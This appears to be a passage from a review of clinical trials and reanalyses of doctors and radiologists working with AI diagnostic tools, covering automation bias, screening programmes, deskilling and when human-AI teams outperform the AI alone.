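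Another trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tried to induce automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's wrong answer but would have been right unaided. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, they worked through six cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants in each group chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

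Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. That difference is averaged over all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores by an average of about 28 points on the cases where the advice was bad.

The 14-point loss combines the harm done by bad advice with the help the comparison group got from good advice on the same cases, so it shouldn't all be attributed to automation bias. Separating the two effects would take a third group with no AI. In the earlier Pakistani trial, doctors without a model scored only 42.6%. They were different doctors in a different study, but the figure suggests that doctors with half-flawed advice may still have done better than they would have with none.

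The doctors given flawed recommendations still put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases. If each planted error put the wrong disease at the top, copying the recommendations would have been right at most half the time. On that assumption, the doctors diagnosed more accurately than the AI they were given, whether by spotting its errors or by not consulting it.

But the researchers built that AI to be wrong on half the cases. With a real model that is right far more often, a doctor has fewer errors to catch and many more correct answers to overrule by mistake. The model's errors may also occur in cases that doctors find hard, whereas planted errors can occur in cases a doctor would have solved easily. The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have had training, but not whether their checking would improve a good model's results.

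### A certified product in 2026

Most of these systems were general chatbots. The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Knitza and colleagues posted as a preprint in late summer 2026, instead tested Prof. Valmed, a language model made for doctors, with European certification for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 doctors from seven institutions in Germany and Norway diagnosed three patients with rheumatic diseases from published case reports. About a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

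Doctors with the software put the correct diagnosis first 33.3% of the time, doctors using their usual resources 35.0%, and the software alone 33.3%. When the correct diagnosis only had to appear among three candidates, doctors with the software scored 49.2%, the software alone 47.6%, and doctors using their usual resources 39.2%, but the difference between the two groups of doctors could be due to chance. Doctors with the software therefore did not measurably outperform the software alone, and did not clearly outperform doctors without it.

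In Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), both groups answered each case before and after using their assigned resources. Accuracy in the software group rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, but doctors with ordinary search tools, who started at 23.3%, improved just as much. Without that second group, the gain would have appeared to come from the software. Everett's second-opinion figures also compare doctors before and after using AI, but there was no group that took a second look without it. Some of the 6.8-point gain may have come from looking again, though her doctors had less to gain from this because they had already used ordinary resources for their first answers.

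Doctors using the software took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, which would be a good reason to buy it if the answers were equally safe. Doctors were overconfident both with and without the software. Those using it had an average confidence of 57% but were right a third of the time. Knitza and colleagues found signs that many doctors relied on the software too much, while few relied on it too little.

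| Trial and model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, US, 2023 (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment, US, 2023–24 (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, AI first, US, 2024–25 (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Diagnosis, AI second, US, 2024–25 (customised GPT-4) | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Diagnosis, Pakistan, 2024–25 (language model) | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
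| Rheumatology, Germany and Norway, 2026 (Prof. Valmed) | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

(The first row gives medians and the others averages. The last row is the share of correct first-choice diagnoses, and the rest are rubric scores, so only figures in the same row are comparable.)

Doctors using AI did not score higher than the AI alone on the main measure in any of these comparisons. The six comparisons provide less evidence than six independent ones would, because three use the same six cases and two share an AI-alone arm. Poor prompting can't fully explain the large gap in 2023, because the doctors in the treatment trial also used ordinary ChatGPT with little training, and they scored about as well as the AI alone. GPT-4's lead over unaided doctors was smaller on those cases, so the doctors using it had a smaller gap to close.

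### Who describes the patient?

In all these trials, the AI alone received a tidy written case. A doctor had seen the patient, decided what to ask and examine, and recorded the findings, and another doctor had often edited the result. The trials therefore measure what the model can do after people have done much of the work. Goh and colleagues gave this as a reason not to read their 2024 result as support for diagnosis without doctors.

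*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people without medical training have to supply the information. The study gave 1,298 adults in the UK short descriptions of a medical problem and asked them to imagine having it at home. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the problem and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or any other method they liked, which was usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

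Given the full description, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did worse than the group without a chatbot, who used their usual methods and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without a chatbot.

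In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, well below their scores when given the full description. One reason is that people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Sometimes the model was also at fault. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

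When the model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants still left it out of their final answers roughly half the time. This is understandable, because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation and only 34% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions.

The models scored 94.9% when given a doctor-written summary. A sick person at home has no such summary and has to describe the problem to the model, so the human can't be removed from the process. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. This needs testing on real people, because when Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it did better than the human participants had.

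Doctors should be much better than the public at deciding what the model needs to know. This may be their main contribution, but trials with written cases can't detect it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, published in September 2026, comes closer to ordinary practice because the AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation, while the doctor was still questioning the patient and forming a view. It still reports a sign of over-reliance on the AI.

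### Contests with no team

The most publicised results of 2026 compare doctors with AI but don't test doctors using AI. Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator has a language model simulate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes how the company tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI started each case with a short summary and had to ask for anything more. A second model held the full record and revealed a finding only when asked for it specifically. This tests whether an AI can decide what to ask, although the answers come from a written record rather than a patient who may be frightened or forgetful.

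In June 2025, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that Microsoft's system had solved up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the comparison included only 21 doctors, who averaged 20%, and that the researchers had restricted the doctors' access to textbooks and colleagues. The peer-reviewed study, published in *Science* in October 2026, found the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026).

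The objection about textbooks is fair if the question is how good doctors are. But the study has a bigger gap as evidence about teams, because no doctors used the system. A score of 85% would leave 15 cases in every hundred for a doctor to correct. The study doesn't show whether she would correct any of them, or how many of the 85 correct diagnoses she would change to wrong ones.

A set of experiments by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess, published in *Science* in April 2026, also lacks this arm. They tested a preview of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. *Reason* magazine reports that the model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for doctors. With emergency patients at the triage stage, o1 found the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in 55.3% and 50%. On five cases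 about what to do next, o1 averaged 89% and doctors averaged 34%.

That last figure nearly matches the median of 34.4% for unaided doctors in Goh's treatment trial, which also used five cases. If the two tests were the same, o1 alone scored about twice as high as doctors did with GPT-4. Replacing GPT-4 with o1 would then have raised scores far more than adding a doctor to GPT-4 did, but these experiments don't show what doctors would have scored with o1.

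## What do radiologists and other image readers do with AI advice?

The trials with written cases mostly report final scores, so we can't tell from them what a doctor did with the model's advice. This is easier to observe in image reading, because a radiologist can estimate the probability of a disease both with and without seeing the AI's estimate. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) collected such estimates from 227 professional radiologists for *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Moehring's comparison of radiologists with AI, mentioned earlier, comes from this experiment.

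Most of the participants worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. They read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The AI was CheXpert, an academic algorithm from 2019 trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of several abnormalities. A radiologist usually also has the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. The researchers tested four set-ups: the X-ray alone, with the AI's output, with this clinical history, and with both.

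For each patient, the radiologist used a slider to estimate the probability of each abnormality, and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories: cloudy patches in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The experiment had three versions. In one, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each set-up, and never saw the same patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four set-ups, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how a radiologist's estimate for the same patient changes when the AI's output is on the screen.

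Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues had five experienced chest radiologists judge every case. They counted an abnormality as present if the average of the five radiologists' probability estimates was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers defined the correct answer in other ways, for instance by keeping only the clear-cut cases.

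### More information, no gain

One measure of accuracy was the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the abnormality than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's unaided estimate scored 0.88, better than 86% of them. The radiologists therefore had some useful information that the AI lacked. Part of it came from the clinical history, which brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's verdicts.

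Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's. But on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's verdicts, and each reading took about 4% longer. Most of these radiologists would have been more accurate if they had simply copied the AI.

In the average, gains in some cases cancel out losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a very low probability of an abnormality, but less accurate when it gave a middling one, and in those middling cases they also made more wrong decisions about treatment. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

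### Counting the same shadow twice

A radiologist who used the AI's output correctly would not become less accurate on average by seeing it, because at worst she could disregard it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists revised their estimates. The model uses odds, the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. It also uses the likelihood ratio of the AI's output, which is how many times more likely that output is when the abnormality is present than when it is absent:

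$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times \log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{odds without AI})$$

Here $b$ is the weight a radiologist gives to the AI's evidence and $d$ is the weight she gives to her own. An ideal reasoner has $b = d = 1$ and calculates the likelihood ratio given what she has already seen on the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that $b$ was 0.26 and $d$ was 0.88. The radiologists gave their own evidence most of its ideal weight, but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve. The paper calls this underweighting of the AI's evidence automation neglect.

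Automation neglect alone wouldn't make a radiologist less accurate. She would adjust her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, which is still better than not adjusting it. The researchers attribute the harm in uncertain cases to overlapping evidence. The radiologists and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, but the radiologists revised their estimates as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs.

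Suppose 20% of patients sent for an X-ray have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. She multiplies the odds by four and gets 1 to 1, or 50%. Then she looks at the AI's output, which is also 50%. If the AI based its estimate on the same shadow, she has learned nothing from it and should stay at 50%. If she treats its output as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by four again to get 4 to 1, or 80%.

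Now suppose the AI missed the shadow but detected a different, equally telling sign that she had overlooked. Then 80% would be correct, although the screen would still show 50%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 59% in both situations, which is too high if the AI detected only the same shadow she did and too low if it found something new. Giving the AI too little weight reduces the error from double counting, but it also underuses the AI's evidence when that evidence is new.

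Ignoring the overlap can even move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's output is 35%, but it usually gives about 50% to an X-ray with this kind of shadow. The lower figure suggests that something else in the image counts against pneumonia, so she should lower her estimate from 50%. If she ignored the overlap, she might raise it instead, because 35% is above the 20% of patients who have pneumonia.

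Agarwal and colleagues calculated that a radiologist who ignored the overlap would move in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's output moved estimates an average of 4.2 percentage points further from the panel's verdict. In another 25.1%, she would move in the right direction without overshooting, and estimates moved 9.5 points closer. In the remaining 52.4%, she might overshoot, and estimates moved 3.2 points further away. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses almost cancel, which fits the lack of an average benefit.

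The model also explains why radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Double counting can produce that pattern, while automation neglect can't. The researchers also considered whether radiologists might raise their estimates but never lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued. That explanation doesn't fit the data, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was there.

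The evidence for double counting is less direct than the evidence that the AI brought no average gain. The researchers did not preregister the double-counting analysis, and it assumes that the radiologists' reported probabilities capture everything their reading had in common with the AI's. Automation neglect has some support from a separate experiment on AI recommendations, in which people also gave the AI too little weight (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026).

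Agarwal and colleagues worked out who should read which X-ray for cloudy patches in the lungs, given these habits, using the AI's probability to assign each case. Even if missing an abnormality does great harm, the best plan involves a radiologist in only about 51% of cases, and the AI decides the other cases alone. In most of the radiologist's cases, she reads without the AI's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, showing them the AI's output would be the best choice much more often. Training might help, but these radiologists had already seen 50 examples of the AI's output and a summary of its accuracy. The researchers caution that the result may not apply to generative AI.

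### Who gains from the advice

With the AI, 48% of the radiologists improved. A hospital could do better than the average if it could predict which ones would improve. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) looked for ways to predict this, using data on 140 radiologists from the same project and 15 abnormalities.

They measured how far each radiologist's probabilities were from the panel's. The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from 1.3 percentage points worse to 1.4 points better. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors were between about 6 and 14 points. For judging whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged more widely, from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would gain.

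Less accurate radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either, although people often assume they do. Yu and colleagues show how a study can find this pattern by mistake. A radiologist who misreads a case through bad luck will probably do better the next time, with or without an AI. If researchers use the same cases to measure both her skill and her improvement, she will look like a weak reader whom the AI helped. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and large gains when they analysed their data this way, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

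The AI's accuracy mattered more. Radiologists benefited less when its errors were larger, both across all abnormalities combined and for about half of the abnormalities individually. How realistically radiologists judge their own accuracy may also matter. Agarwal and colleagues report that Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed their data and found larger gains among radiologists who judged themselves more realistically.

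### When the suggestion is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the AI is plainly wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had made up but presented as the output of a new AI system. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

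| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. As with the planted errors in Pakistan, part of the gap between the columns comes from losing good advice rather than from automation bias. As *Augmentation or erosion* points out, the study measured responses to a simulated system, so its percentages don't measure how often a real product misleads people.

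A small study of brain scans has a cleaner baseline because nine readers judged the same 20 cases with and without an AI that looks for aneurysms (weak bulges in blood vessels). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 when it wrongly flagged an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave the all-clear in 19 of 30 readings either way. Experience seems to protect readers in both studies, though it didn't predict who gained from the AI in Yu's.

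An AI can also mislead by flagging nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at those images less thoroughly, which may explain why they caught fewer cancers.

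Dratsch's readers accepted too much of the AI's advice, whereas Agarwal's radiologists gave it too little weight. Both findings can be true. Dratsch's readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, and they had to choose a category, so a suggestion either changed the answer completely or not at all. Agarwal's figure is also an average across many readings, so it would not show whether a radiologist resisted good advice on one case and accepted bad advice on the next.

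Trust also changes with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an approved AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected about half and others almost none. Patient mortality didn't change. The growing agreement could mean that radiologists had learned how reliable the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it carefully, and agreement rates can't show which.

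### Screening programmes that share out the reading

Laboratory studies usually show a person the AI's answer and record what happens, but breast screening can use AI in other ways. In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. An AI can rank mammograms by risk so that radiologists spend their time on the ones that need it.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers without AI. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them. AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than the usual screening and reduced the radiologists' reading workload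 by 44%.

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if it prevents harm later, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. This was enough to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, which was the trial's aim.

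The trial didn't establish a reduction in interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference is still often presented as a 12% reduction, for instance in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. There were also fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

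The gain in sensitivity is firmer. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, so the percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it. That is about 76 more cancers found at screening, but only 11 fewer that turned up before the next round. Many of the others may be slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, and a few might never have caused harm. Catching cancers a round earlier may still be valuable, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how much it helps.

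### A safety net in Germany

In PRAIM, a German study of AI support in breast screening, every mammogram still had two readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI made a prediction only when its confidence was high. It tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged the mammogram unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

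With this safety net, the radiologist does her first reading without the alert, so the AI has less chance to influence her search. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose alerts were accepted, 204 had breast cancer that the radiologist had initially missed. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and it will take longer follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer.

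After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, but this difference could be due to chance. More than half of the additional detections were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, some of which would never become dangerous.

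The adjustment matters because PRAIM was not a randomised trial. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged "normal" with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. That left more cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to mammograms that could plausibly have ended up in either group, and several checks gave similar results. MASAI is still the stronger evidence because it was randomised.

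| | MASAI (Sweden) | PRAIM (Germany) |
|---|---|---|
| How women entered each group | Random assignment | Radiologists chose the software |
| What the AI changed | One reader or two, plus marks on the image | "Normal" tags and late alerts, still two readers |
| Cancers found | 29% more | 17.6% more |
| Women recalled | 2.2% against 2.0% (interim results) | 3.7% against 3.8% |
| Reading workload | 44% less | Not compared directly |
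| AI-alone arm | None | None |

Both studies compare AI-supported reading with ordinary reading by two radiologists, not with AI alone. They are strong evidence of augmentation, but they can't show synergy.

PRAIM comes closest to testing AI alone in its results for mammograms that the AI tagged as normal. There were 154,891 of these in the AI group. Radiologists read them anyway, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers. That is one cancer for roughly every 7,700 mammograms and 95 recalls, which is a lot of reading and false alarms for each cancer the AI had missed. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in ordinary screening, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. The calculation removes radiologists only from the easiest cases and leaves them the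 uncertain ones, so it supports partial automation but provides little evidence about removing radiologists altogether.

British data do include the AI alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, published in 2026, tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from five National Health Service screening services. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%, counting cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women and the first reader 95.2%, so the AI raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. This comparison doesn't test the AI against a radiologist who uses it. When the researchers ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the incoming images differed from the earlier ones and the researchers had to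 reset the system's threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious.

### After the AI is switched off

All these comparisons use unaided human performance as a fixed baseline, but a Polish study raises the possibility that working with AI lowers it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres were in a randomised trial, so the AI was on for some days and off for others.

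The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on days when the AI was off in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients without it afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

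If the AI caused the fall, trials of AI assistance may overstate its benefit. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterward, they found them in 25.3% of patients with the AI and 22.4% without it. A trial that started after the AI's introduction would show a gain because it would compare only the two later rates.

But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to work through their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each patient, and the researchers had no data on how long the examinations took. The mix of patients changed too, possibly in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

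The fall was also uneven, at 15 points among the five female doctors and 3 points among the 14 men, and the men's figure could be due to chance. It was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, where the rate might have dropped anyway if the earlier figure had been unusually high. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Even if the AI was responsible, "loss of skill" may be the wrong description. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who are used to AI help may become less motivated and less focused without it. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that when a tool reliably takes over one part of the job, doctors shift their attention to other parts. They recommend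 regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors say the study generates a hypothesis, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

By contrast, a longer study found no decline in what doctors detected without AI, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years, using more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better even when the AI was off, while the others neither improved nor declined. This study was observational too, and its research team included developers of the AI system.

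## Under what conditions can a team beat its better member?

Most of the studies so far report how often the team was right, but not which of the AI's answers the person changed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalyses seven clinical studies that did record those changes. In each, clinicians answered on their own, saw the AI's answer, then gave a final answer.

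### Eight possible outcomes

The table describes each reading with three digits, which stand for the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, in that order. A 1 means right and a 0 means wrong. In a 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept her answer. In a 010, the AI was right but the person kept her wrong answer. The table counts all eight outcomes for two of the studies, one in which radiologists read knee MRI scans and one in which clinicians judged how active a patient's ulcerative colitis was.

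| Code | Person at first | AI | Final answer | Knee scans | Ulcerative colitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 2,933 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 15 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 494 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 141 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 174 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 345 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 52 |
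| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 182 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 4,336 |

The team is right whenever the last digit is 1, and the AI is right whenever the middle digit is 1. If we subtract the AI's accuracy from the team's, 111 and 011 appear on both sides and cancel:

$$\text{team} - \text{AI} = P(101) + P(001) - P(010) - P(110)$$

The terms with a plus sign are AI errors that the team put right. Those with a minus sign are correct AI answers that it spoiled. The comparison with the person alone works the same way:

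$$\text{team} - \text{person} = P(011) + P(001) - P(100) - P(110)$$

On a yes-or-no question, 001 and 110 are odd outcomes, because the person and the AI agree and she then gives the opposite answer. Suppose that never happens. The team's lead over the AI is then just $P(101) - P(010)$, so the team beats the AI only if the person is right more often than wrong when she holds out against it. Campagner and colleagues call this condition human correction:

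$$P(\text{AI wrong} \mid \text{person's answer kept against the AI's}) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When the AI is stronger than the person, the team achieves synergy if it beats the AI. If the person leaves agreed answers alone, this happens exactly when human correction holds. When the person is stronger, the team must beat her instead, so in the cases where she switches to the AI's answer, her own must have been wrong more often than right.

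This follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it, and we can't use it to predict which teams will succeed. But it does reduce the number of cases we need to examine. When the AI is the stronger member, we can ignore every case except those where the person overruled it.

### The right answer was usually available

The knee radiologists were right in 76.3% of readings on their own, the AI in 80.2%, and the team in 77.3%. In 440 readings, the radiologists kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. They were right in 202 of these and wrong in 238, so overriding the AI lowered the team's accuracy. In another 12 readings, they abandoned an answer they shared with the AI, and were right to do so only once. Together, these decisions left the team with 46 fewer correct readings than the AI out of 1,548, which accounts for the three-point gap between them.

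In 94.6% of readings, at least one of the two had been right at the outset. A team that always picked the right one would have scored 94.6%, so the knowledge was mostly there and the choosing failed. (The figure flatters the pair a little. On a yes-or-no question, two people tossing coins will include a right answer 75% of the time.)

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, considers using this perfect chooser as the benchmark for high-stakes decisions. A team that always picks one of the two answers could never beat it, however skilled its members. The benchmark is therefore good for measuring how far a team falls short of its potential, but ill-suited to deciding whether to add a person, because no hospital has a perfect chooser to use instead.

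The counts also show how the radiologists failed to choose well between their own answers and the AI's. They disagreed with the AI in 507 readings and changed their minds in only 67 of them. In these cases they kept 91% of their correct answers and 84% of their wrong ones, so the AI's disagreement barely helped them tell which were which.

It is useful to have a name for this. Take only the disagreements, and divide the share of her right answers that a person keeps by the share of her wrong answers that she keeps. Call the result her selectivity. If agreed answers never change, human correction holds when

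$$\text{selectivity} > \frac{\text{disagreements where the AI is right}}{\text{disagreements where the person is right}}$$

The AI was right in 284 of the knee disagreements and the radiologists in 223, so the radiologists needed a selectivity above 1.27 to beat the AI alone. Theirs was 1.08. Someone who overrules the AI at random has a selectivity of 1, and will always make a stronger AI's results less accurate.

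### Seven clinical studies

The next table applies the same calculation to all seven sets of counts.

| Task | AI | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Selectivity | Needed to beat the AI | Synergy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 1.08 | 1.27 | No |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 1.45 | 2.08 | No |
| Bleeding, bowel videos | Simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 1.34 | 2.11 | No |
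| Inflammation, small bowel | Simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 1.29 | 1.35 | No |
| Ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 1.17 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Growths in the large bowel | Real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 2.74 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | Real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 4.70 | 0.94 | Yes |

Synergy occurred in the three studies where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and not in the four where the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same split in their pooled experiments.

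In the four failures, clinicians did worse than the AI alone because they too often overruled it when it was right. They kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, and they would have tied with the AI if they had deferred to it every time. These counts don't fit well with the explanation from Campagner and colleagues, who call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI erodes people's willingness to correct it, so that nobody catches its mistakes.

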